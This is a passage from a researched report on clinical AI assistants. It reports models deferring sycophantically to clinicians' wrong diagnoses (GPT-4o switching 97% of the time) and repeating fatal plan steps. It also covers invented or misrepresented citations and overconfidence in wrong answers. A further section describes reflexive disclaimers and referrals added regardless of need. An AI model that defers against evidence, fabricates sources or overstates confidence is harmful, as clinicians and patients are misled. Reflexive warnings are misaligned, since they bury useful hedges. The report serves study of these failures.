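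The prompts worked less well on the most dangerous steps. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once without an added prompt, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one. Expressing doubt is worthwhile because it takes only a few words, but it isn't enough to make a dangerous plan safe to share.

### What a model's agreement is worth

Lopez and colleagues also had the simulated clinician dispute the models' diagnoses. When a model's diagnosis was wrong, the clinician argued for the right one, and when it was right, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's view 100% of the time when the clinician was right and 97% of the time when the clinician was wrong.

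The ratio between those two rates measures how much a clinician learns when a model changes its answer to match hers. Suppose her answer and the model's differ, one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be the right one.

| Model | Switches when the clinician is right | Switches when the clinician is wrong | Chance that she is right, given a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 51% |
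| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% |
| GPT-5, most resistant setting | 26.3% | 6.2% | 81% |

The last column applies Bayes' rule to the published rates and is approximate because the two kinds of argument involved different cases. Persuading GPT-4o to switch to the clinician's diagnosis is almost no evidence that the clinician is right. A switch by GPT-5 at its most resistant setting is stronger evidence but happens less often. At that setting, GPT-5 also kept a wrong diagnosis nearly three quarters of the time when the clinician was right.

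Giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis affected models differently. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician explained the wrong one and 16.5% of the time when she only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, giving up the correct diagnosis 42.9% of the time with an explanation and 73.9% without one. A clinician who uses several assistants therefore can't rely on one way of presenting her view to keep them all from abandoning a correct diagnosis.

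For these reasons, the average loss of 5.4 points may also understate the risk from a confident clinician. The misleading list only left out the right diagnosis, whereas real clinicians often ask about one wrong diagnosis and defend it. On the other hand, the companies have since released newer models, and these cases were much harder than most cases clinicians ask about.

### Whether clinicians' and assistants' errors add up

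A second opinion is most useful when the two parties make different mistakes. A paper in JAMA Internal Medicine argues that clinicians' reasoning errors and chatbots' errors compound instead of cancelling out, according to a newsletter for clinicians, *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026).

The results from Lopez and colleagues support a weaker version of that claim. Out of every 100 cases in which the physician's list lacked the right diagnosis, GPT-5 without reasoning named it in about 75 when it saw only the case, and in about 65 when it also saw the misleading list and plan. Sharing the list and plan first therefore raised the number of cases in which neither the physician nor the model had the diagnosis from about 25 to about 35. That is a large increase, but the model still supplied the missing diagnosis in most cases, so many of the physician's errors could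 have been corrected.

A model's errors may overlap with the physician's even when she keeps her opinion to herself, because models learn from text that clinicians wrote. *Cognitive bias in clinical large language models* (Mahajan, Obermeyer and colleagues, 2025) warns that models may inherit clinicians' biases and amplify them. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a Mayo Clinic study in which GPT-4 made reasoning errors in 23% of its interpretations of cancer patients' notes. The most common were anchoring (fixing on an early detail) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for a first impression), both familiar mistakes among physicians. A case that misleads a physician in this way is likelier than average to mislead a model too, so the two probably miss more of the same cases than their average error rates would suggest.

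### Keeping the second opinion independent

The simplest protection is for the clinician to write down her own diagnosis or dose, send the assistant only the facts, and then compare its answer with hers. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer before sharing any human reasoning, at least with models that conform easily. Writing her answer first also helps the clinician avoid deferring to the AI.

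The diagnosis a clinician suspects affects which facts she reports, so her question can still be biased even if she leaves the diagnosis out. A physician who suspects a clot in the lung will mention the swollen leg but may leave out the rash. She should include findings that don't fit the suspected diagnosis, as well as important normal results.

The order and wording of the facts can also change the AI's answer. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, describes an experiment by Wang and Redelmeier in which GPT-4 listed a lung clot as a possible diagnosis 100% of the time when the case opened with coughing up blood, but 26% of the time when the same case opened with the patient's chronic lung disease. GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of answers when the case gave survival rates and in 12% when it gave the equivalent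 death rates, a bigger difference than earlier studies had found among physicians. GPT-4 is now an old model, and even then, switching between survival and death rates didn't have this effect on Gemini 1.0 Pro. But a clinician facing a close decision can still reorder the facts, ask again in a new conversation, and see whether the answer changes.

An assistant that reads the patient's record depends less on which facts the clinician includes. But the record contains earlier diagnoses, and a wrong one could mislead the model just as a wrong diagnosis in the question could. Developers could test for this by removing old diagnoses from a sample of records and checking how often the answers change.

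Sometimes the clinician has to share her plan because she wants it checked. She can say how unsure she is and ask what would count against the plan, instead of asking whether it is right. The software can run the question twice, once with her opinion removed. It should show her the two results separately and mark which items came from her, because Lopez and colleagues warn that merging human and machine reasoning brings back the risk of anchoring, even if the two were separate until then.

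A clinician who needs a dose can ask "What dose of enoxaparin?" and give the patient's age, sex, weight, creatinine and reason for treatment. Asking "Is 50 mg twice a day all right?" suggests an answer. The reply should show the inputs, the formula, the calculated creatinine clearance of 21 mL/min and the label's cut-off of 30. A physician who expected 100 mg a day because the laboratory reported 32 can then see why the laboratory's figure differs from the calculated one and decide which to use.

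## Disclaimers and hedging in answers to professionals

A disclaimer is a general warning that an assistant attaches to an answer regardless of its content, such as "I am an AI, not a doctor, and this is not medical advice." A hedge states how uncertain a particular claim is and why, as in "The trials behind this dose enrolled few people over 80."

A disclaimer warns readers who might mistake fluent prose for a professional's opinion, and it may help the company that runs the assistant if someone sues. It is of little use to a physician treating a patient, because she knows that she is using software and doesn't need to be told to consult a doctor. A hedge is more useful to her because it marks a particular claim as uncertain, which helps her decide what to look up before she signs an order.

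### How often assistants add disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested language models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions taken from common internet searches. They also gave 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs to models that can read images. Every model got each item three times. Among answers to the questions, the share with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. For images, the reported share fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025.

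The decline is real, but those figures measure it imprecisely. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The years are the models' release dates, since the team ran all the tests in early 2025. The 1.05% figure also looks too low, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. The rates given for the four models from 2025 average about 10%.

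The disclaimers also depended more on the topic than on the danger of a mistake. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can easily kill someone. With images, however, models added more disclaimers when the pictures showed serious disease. According to Morton, in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, companies have been largely free to drop disclaimers because no consistent, enforceable rule requires them.

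*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) covers 908 answers that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 gave to 227 real patients' questions in July 2025. In 97% of them, the model told the patient to see a professional. Most of the gap between this count and that of Sharma and colleagues comes from definitions, because Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. By 2025, assistants had mostly stopped stating that they weren't doctors, but they still advised patients to see one in nearly every answer.

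Two raters had sorted the patients' questions by urgency, so the answers also show when a referral is informative. All four models urged patients more strongly to see a doctor as urgency rose. But three of them usually recommended a visit even in low-urgency cases, where the raters thought online advice was enough to begin with. Urgent referrals matched the raters' judgments much more closely. Low-urgency questions made up 34% of the set but only 15 (7%) of the 213 cases in which a model advised the patient to get help at once.

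Researchers disagree about whether an assistant should get credit for disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues want one on every medical answer. *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark of answers to health questions in two languages, grades "liability hedging" from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more intrusive hedging. An assistant that did well on one measure would therefore do badly on the other. The counts by Sharma and colleagues and by Reis both used patients' questions, so neither shows what clinicians need.

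### What changes when a clinician asks

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, varied who was asking. They wrote 19 mental health cases in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative, and a person describing themselves. From 41 models they collected 35,055 answers. The models advised consulting a professional in 66% of answers to clinicians and 95% of answers to everyone else. They said that they weren't doctors, or weren't qualified to give medical advice, in 6% and 14%. Individual models differed widely, as these five show:

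| Model | "Consult a professional": clinician | "Consult a professional": patient | "Not a doctor": clinician | "Not a doctor": patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 43% | 99% | 0% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 99% | 0% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 54% | 93% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 77% | 100% | 7% | 40% |

The oddest result came from Qwen 3.5 Plus, which told clinicians that it wasn't a doctor in 87% of answers.

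The gap between clinicians and others has more than one cause. The clinician's version included the diagnosis in all 17 cases that had one, while the patient's version included it in seven, so the models may have sent patients to a professional partly to get a diagnosis. Advice to consult someone can also be useful to a clinician, such as a suggestion that a family doctor involve a psychiatrist before starting clozapine. The count doesn't distinguish such advice from stock phrases, and human coders often disagreed about what to include.

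Hedges changed along with the disclaimers. For generalised anxiety, a clinician might read that she could give clonazepam, a sedative, at 0.25 to 0.5 mg for two to four weeks while an antidepressant takes effect, whereas a patient would read that tolerance and dependence develop quickly. Of 541 answers that mentioned clonazepam or a related sedative, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that such drugs aren't a first choice. Models can evidently attach a condition to the claim that needs it without adding the disclaimer.

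*ROUNDS* (2026) found that a wrong diagnosis lowered models' accuracy more when it appeared to come from a clinician. On one set of dermatology cases, their final accuracy averaged 34.1% after misleading advice from a clinician and 61.0% when the advice came from a layperson. An assistant that drops its disclaimers for clinicians therefore has to state its disagreements with them more firmly.

### Why a warning on every answer carries no information

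Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. If all 1,000 carry a disclaimer, the clinician can't use it to decide which answers to check, because each one still has a 10% chance of being wrong.

Suppose the software flags only some of 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong. If it flags 70% of the wrong answers and mistakenly flags 10% of the right ones, it flags 70 wrong answers and 90 right ones.

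| Warning | Answers marked | Wrong among marked answers | Wrong among unmarked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer on every answer | 1,000 | 10% | None are unmarked |
| No warning | 0 | None are marked | 10% |
| Selective flag | 160 | 44% | 3.6% |

A clinician who has time to check 160 answers can find up to 70 errors by checking the flagged ones. If she picked 160 at random from answers that all carried the same disclaimer, she would expect to find 16. The flag helps because it is seven times as likely to mark a wrong answer as a right one. A disclaimer on every answer marks right and wrong answers equally often, however strongly the company words it.

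As the assistant improves, a larger share of a flag's warnings are false alarms. If 10 of the 1,000 answers are wrong instead of 100, the same flag marks seven wrong answers and 99 right ones, so about 93% of its warnings are false alarms. About 0.3% of unmarked answers are wrong. The flag still separates good answers from bad ones as well as before, but a clinician who checks a dozen flagged answers in a row and finds nothing wrong may stop checking. Developers would need to set a stricter threshold for flagging, which would miss more errors, or reserve the flag for mistakes that could do serious harm.

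### What happened to alerts in hospital software

Drug-order alerts in hospitals show how clinicians respond to repeated warnings. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of alerts about drug interactions. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), which pooled a different set of studies, reports a rate of 90%. Many overrides are sensible. The share that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another, so the override rate alone doesn't measure harm. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit that extends to true alerts.

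Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for causes of alert fatigue in three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share that repeated an earlier reminder about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders didn't fade over the following months.

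These comparisons between clinicians weren't an experiment, but they suggest that volume and repetition do more damage than time. A disclaimer under every answer adds both. A physician who asks 40 questions a month would read the same sentence 40 times, and it would distract her from any hedge in the same reply.

How much a reader must do in response to a warning also seems to matter. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital that flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024. Some flags only notified the physician, who could carry on. Others required her to change the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it, and the rest required her to change it.

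| What the flag required | Flagged prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99% |
| A change or a written reason | 54.2% |
| A change | 96.9% |

The figure in the last row is high almost by definition, and the hospital put different kinds of problems at different levels, so the difference between the first two rows isn't due only to the extra step. Still, a notice that requires no action from the physician is the closest thing in hospital software to a disclaimer, and it stopped one prescription in 100. The hospital stopped 67.8% of the prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency but 1.7% of those flagged for treating the wrong condition. Physicians may accept a correction to a number more readily than a challenge to their judgment, but the rules about conditions may also have been worse.

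### Whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy

The obvious criterion for deciding which answers to flag is the model's own confidence. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

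*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, 100 in each of 20 specialties. After each answer, the model rated its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
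| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points |

Gemini was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but overconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy varied more by subject than among the better models. Averaged across models, it was 4.1 points for questions about skin and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. One overall figure for a model can therefore mislead a clinician who asks mostly about one field.

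For a flag to be useful, a clinician needs the model to express less confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that was right 90% of the time and called every answer 90% certain would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence would be no more help than a disclaimer in telling which answers were wrong.

In *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 answered 17.2% of 500 exam questions wrongly and stated confidence of 80% or more in about a fifth of those wrong answers. Flagging every answer below 80% confidence would have caught the other roughly four fifths of its errors, but it would probably have marked a great many right answers too, because GPT-5's average confidence was only 81%. For the older GPT-4o, the same flag would have caught about one error in six.

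The researchers also added warnings to the questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be missing, and the models' confidence barely moved. They count this as a failure, but the questions hadn't changed and accuracy stayed level, so the models were arguably right to ignore the warnings. In a second, more troubling test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option 19% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one. Its average confidence did fall, from 81% to 69%, which reflected some doubt that wasn't evident in its answers.

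Exam questions make a model's stated confidence look more reliable than it is. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested older models on explaining radiology to patients, which is closer to what assistants write every day. Stated confidence had almost no relation to accuracy (the highest correlation was 0.12), and the models presented 88.4% of their worst errors with high confidence. Instead of asking a model for a number, developers can read the probability it assigned to its answer. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, those probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did for all the models, but the improvement for GPT-4o, the best of them, was slight. They are easiest to use when the answer is a single letter. A treatment plan contains dozens of claims, and the probability of its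 exact wording is a poor guide to whether any one of them is correct.

Clinicians rarely see even the stated number unless they ask. General practice trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said that assistants could sound very certain and mention their limits only when challenged.

### A signal from other models

A flag can also come from outside the model that wrote the answer. In the second trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians worked through cases with ChatGPT-5.1 advice that contained planted errors. Some also saw colour-coded ratings of the advice, which the researchers drew from three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

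That is a useful gain for something a reader can take in at a glance. It is roughly half the 14 points that physicians lost to flawed advice in the team's first trial, although the assistants differed. The method should work best on errors that one model makes and others don't. If all four models learned the same outdated dose, the ratings will be falsely reassuring. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than errors a model makes on its own.

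General information about the assistant seems to have less effect. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, giving physicians extra information about a decision tool did not significantly change their confidence in their decisions.

When only some answers carry a warning, clinicians may read the absence of one as approval. Chanda and colleagues found in the dermatology experiment that physicians resisted wrong answers much less when the citations seemed to support them, and the absence of a flag could have a similar effect. If clinicians catch half of the 100 wrong answers when there is no flag, 50 get through. If a flag marks 70 of those answers, and clinicians catch 80% of the marked errors but only 20% of the unmarked ones, 14 marked and 24 unmarked errors get through. That total of 38 is an improvement, but if the flag marked only 40 of the wrong answers, 56 would get through, more than with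 no flag. These catch rates are invented, but they show why a developer should measure how many errors a flag misses before showing the flag to anyone.

### The case for keeping disclaimers

A licensed clinician may still be tired or inexperienced in the subject they're asking about, like a resident at the end of a night shift or a dermatologist asking about a blood thinner. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. A one-sentence disclaimer at the end of an answer is easy for the company to add, and it might prompt a tired clinician to look up a dose.

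There is some evidence that disclaimers can change behaviour. Reis cites one experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional, and another in which disclaimers had little effect on how people saw or used AI-generated content. Neither result applies well to clinicians. For a physician, contacting a health professional means calling a colleague, and the disclaimer doesn't indicate when she should do that.

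The tired resident is also the reader most likely to skip a sentence she has seen hundreds of times. If the worry is that she is junior or working outside her field, the assistant can address that directly. Several products already have access to their users' profession, and some could have access to their specialty. A dermatologist who asks about apixaban could get a sentence about the interactions that a cardiologist would check by habit. Sharma and colleagues themselves want disclaimers that adapt to the severity of the case and the potential for harm, and a warning adapted that closely would nearly be a hedge.

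A disclaimer could lead to more wrong answers if clinicians heeded it. In the dermatology experiment, the assistant's advice corrected 110 answers and turned 17 right answers wrong. Suppose a general warning had made clinicians ignore half of the advice behind each kind of change. It would have saved eight or nine right answers but lost 55 corrections. General distrust helps only when the advice does more harm than good, and in that case it would be better to withdraw the assistant.

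A general warning seems worth keeping if it tells a clinician that the assistant can't access the patient's record or that its library stops at a certain date, because both facts affect what she should type and check. She needs to read this warning when she first uses the product and again when it changes. If the company's lawyers want a permanent notice, it can go at the edge of the screen, where it doesn't take up space in the answer.

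### A poor hedge and a good one

The 82-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg should get 2.5 mg of apixaban twice a day. A poorly hedged answer to her physician might read:

"Apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily may be appropriate for some older patients, but dosing can vary depending on individual factors. Please consult a healthcare professional before making any changes."

This is all true, but it applies to almost any drug. "May", "some" and "can vary" make the dose sound uncertain even though the label specifies it. The physician can't tell which individual factors matter or whether she has already supplied them. She may distrust a correct answer, or learn to skip such sentences and later miss one that matters.

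A better version might read:

"Her apixaban dose is 2.5 mg twice a day. The US label halves the dose if two of three criteria apply, and she meets two because she is over 80 and weighs no more than 60 kg. Her weight is close to the cut-off, so a recent measurement is important. Above 60 kg, the dose is 5 mg twice a day unless her creatinine is at least 1.5 mg/dL. I don't have her medication list, but the label advises against combining apixaban at this dose with itraconazole or a similar drug."

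This answer is longer, but each sentence could change what the physician does. The assistant states the dose without hedging because the rule is explicit. It is unsure about two facts about the patient, and the physician can settle both in a minute by weighing the patient and reading her medication list. As with the enoxaparin dose that depended on the formula, the assistant gives the cut-off in units that the physician can read directly. It doesn't give a percentage, because the physician couldn't tell from "92% confident" that she should weigh the patient.

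The last two sentences also cover the itraconazole interaction. A confidence score wouldn't reveal if that interaction had been left out, because a high score for the dose can be justified even when the answer doesn't mention the other drug.

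## Citing sources a clinician can check

When an assistant cites the US drug label for a dose, the physician can look it up there. How much that protects her patient depends on whether the source exists, says what the assistant claims, applies to this patient, and is current. Peng and Feng (2026) warn in *When fluency outpaces provenance* that an ordinary reference list often confirms only that a source exists, and not always reliably.

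A dangerous answer can have a real citation that seems to support it. If an assistant recommends 5 mg of apixaban for the 82-year-old woman and cites the label, the label does list 5 mg as the usual dose, but it lists half that for patients like her. A physician who opened the link and searched for "5 mg" would find it and might stop reading there.

### Whether the source exists

Invented references are now rare in at least one clinical tool. For *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (2026), Lotan, Omar and colleagues gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 citations it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals. The study did not test whether the sources supported what OpenEvidence wrote.

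General chatbots have done much worse. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* covers 2,736 references the chatbot gave for recommendations in orthopaedic guidelines. It invented 195 of them (7%), the same fault that has led lawyers to cite invented cases in court. Only 49% were correct in every detail. The most common mistake, in 37% of references, was a wrong PubMed number, which can send a reader to an unrelated paper. In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, researchers couldn't verify 15 of 45 references, though all 45 came from a single output.

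Retrieval mostly prevents invented citations because the model doesn't have to recall a title. But a real paper that the model retrieves may cite invented ones. Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million papers. About one in 277 of those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

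### Whether the source supports the claim

The best-known test of whether cited sources support a model's answer is SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. The software checks each statement in an answer against the sources the model cited. A statement passes if at least one source supports it, and an answer is fully supported only if every statement passes. The team ran it on seven models and 800 medical questions, covering 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, and doctors' independent assessments backed up the results.

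Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If these statements were spread at random, about half of answers with only two statements would contain one. Most medical answers make more than two statements, so the unsupported ones must have been concentrated in some answers. A clinician who finds one bad citation therefore has reason to distrust the others in the same answer.

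Those models are now old. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, set 14 newer ones a harder task. Each model answered 222 questions from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Software checked that the quotation was in the guideline, and a second model judged whether it supported the whole claim. Where a quotation fell short because the claim contained extra details, the researchers also searched the guideline sections the model had read for the missing support. These are five of the results:

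| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the shortfall in the better models came from quoting too little. Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation included only the drug and dose, not when to start. Outright contradictions were rare, at two in about 7,000 claims. Models also overstated the strength of recommendations, for example by changing "should" to "must". Claude Opus 5 did this in 40 of 645 claims, and a hurried reader could easily miss it because the quotation is about the right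 drug and patient.

These results are probably better than clinicians would get in practice, because the researchers wrote the questions so that the guidelines could answer them. However, telling the models that quotations must support every point of a claim improved most of their scores.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested whether cited papers supported the claims made in answers to unsolved research questions, which no guideline settles. One judging model classified 13% of 3,342 real references from DeepSeek-V4 as not supporting the claim, and another classified 8% that way. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in the papers.

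Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for OpenEvidence or its competitors. Paije Wilson and four colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence about drug treatment and found inaccuracies in how it summarised its sources, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice for health librarians. A clinician therefore shouldn't take the absence of fabricated references as evidence that the tool has summarised its references accurately.

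A statement can also match its source and still be wrong. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI summaries above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 57% of the statements that had citations. How well a summary matched its sources was unrelated to how accurate it was by physicians' criteria. This is plausible because a model can cite a poor page for something true that it learned in training, or accurately repeat a mistaken page. Opening a source can show that the assistant misreported it, but the clinician still has to judge whether the source is reliable.

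### Whether it applies and is current

Applicability is harder to automate because it depends on facts about the patient, such as location, that the source's author never saw. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries ran the same ten searches on OpenEvidence and told it where they worked. They rated the answers to US searches as more consistent with management guidelines than the answers to searches elsewhere. The clinicians were also the study's authors and produced only 80 ratings, but the result makes sense for a tool that relies heavily on American journals and guidelines.

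Often no study matches the patient. Paragi's *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that Atropos Health, a company that produces studies from patient records, analysed about 3,000 complex questions from physicians and found that published literature answered about 44% of them. The company sells such studies, so it had an interest in a low figure. Still, an assistant that always attaches a reference will often have to cite one about people who are younger, healthier or on fewer drugs than the patient.

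Sources also go out of date, sometimes between a clinician's question and the patient's next visit. An answer about enoxaparin from early 2026 would predate the statement on kidney formulas that five pharmacy organisations backed in June. OpenEvidence can email users about updates on questions they asked earlier, according to a review of its features, also titled *OpenEvidence*. That helps with treatment that continues for months, if the physician remembers which patient the question was about.

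### How often clinicians open the sources

Most doctors who spoke to NBC said they click the links only when they get an unexpected result, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. Medical trainees report checking more often. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, 67% of the students and residents who used such tools said they compared the output with validated sources most of the time or always. People tend to overstate good habits in surveys, so the true rate is probably lower. The companies could use their logs to measure how often clinicians click, but none seems to have published a figure.

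Measured rates of source checking are far lower among the general public. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a finding by Chapekis and Lieb that people clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of their visits to pages with such a summary. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT's users checked references more than users of the other chatbots did, but they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time, and satisfaction was still high. Clinicians should click more often because they have more at stake, but they also have less time.

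OpenEvidence returned an average of 33 citations per prompt in the study by Lotan and colleagues. A physician who spent one minute on each would need over half an hour per answer, or 22 hours a month for 40 questions. Reading one source per answer for two minutes would take 80 minutes a month. Checking is slower still without usable references. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, where three of the four models gave no citations, researchers spent 10 to 60 minutes per review evaluating and fact-checking the answers.

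If checking takes longer than the visit allows, the physician can act on the unchecked answer, put off the decision or do what she would have done without the assistant. For a drug the patient will take for years, she can also prescribe now, read the label after clinic and phone the patient if the dose was wrong. She can't do this with an injection the nurse is about to give.

A physician with limited time would do better to open the source for whichever claim would hurt the patient most if it were wrong than to check only the answers that surprise her. Checking only for surprises is reasonable, but it misses errors that agree with what she already believed. If she proposes the wrong dose of enoxaparin and the assistant repeats it, the answer won't surprise her, so she won't check it.

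### Whether citations persuade without being read

Peng and Feng suggest that when checking is laborious, citations may act as a signal to stop looking. They haven't tested this, but physicians' ratings of OpenEvidence and three general models are consistent with it. Feng and colleagues randomly assigned about two thirds of their raters to see answers without citations, and used those ratings for the main analysis. OpenEvidence's biggest lead in that analysis was for the quality of its sources, which the raters couldn't see. They must have judged by the studies and guidelines mentioned in the text, or by its general tone. Raters who compared the same two answers also agreed little better than chance about which was easier to verify (kappa 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Raters who saw the citations gave broadly similar results, so a high score for verifiability is weak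 evidence that anyone could verify the answer.

Reading the sources doesn't always help. Physicians in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues had examined every source, and still gave in to wrong answers more often when those answers seemed well supported. The questions involved may also have been harder. But a physician who doesn't know the answer can easily mistake a passage on the right topic for support.

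A model's explanation can't replace a source, because the model would probably generate a justification for whatever dose it gave, while the rule in the drug label stays the same. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that GPT-5 did at least as well as senior orthopaedic trainees on their 2024 exam, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, even in correct answers with otherwise sound reasoning. An explanation is still useful when the clinician can redo the steps, as with a creatinine clearance calculation.

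### What makes an answer checkable

A checkable answer links each important claim to the passage that supports it and shows the passage beside the claim. If it links only to a 60-page guideline, the clinician has to find the passage herself. For a dose, the passage should normally come from the drug label, because a trial report gives the dose its participants took and may not cover patients with failing kidneys. The answer should also give the date and version of any guideline and briefly describe the participants in any study, so that the clinician can compare them with her patient.

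The answer should also mark what the assistant inferred. For the 82-year-old woman with a clot who weighs 50 kg, the parts of an answer about enoxaparin have different kinds of support:

| Part of the answer | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1 mg/kg once a day if clearance is below 30 mL/min | The dosing section of the 2026 US label |
| Her clearance is 21 mL/min | A calculation from the age, weight and creatinine the physician typed |
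| Cockcroft–Gault is a suitable formula | Inference, since the dosing section names no formula |
| 50 mg once a day | The three rows above |

The physician can check the first row by reading one sentence and the second by looking at her own numbers. She might disagree with the third, which a single reference to the label at the end of the answer would have hidden. US rules on decision support software also depend partly on whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, as a later section explains.

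Some products already do part of this. The hospital assistant that Yuksel describes lists the title and date of each patient document it used, and opens outside references in a window within the patient record. Pennic (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* that OpenEvidence added a feature in July 2026 that scores the certainty of the literature it cites. Such a score could help a physician choose between two papers. But even an excellent trial with a high grade may not apply to her patient, so the grade needs to appear next to the passage and the study population.

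### Advertising and publisher licensing

The advertisements that pay for OpenEvidence appear during the five seconds or so before an answer. The company told the New York Times that ads accompany 5% of questions, according to the Miami Herald article. That is about two questions a month for someone who asks 40, and 1.5 million of the 30 million questions asked each month.

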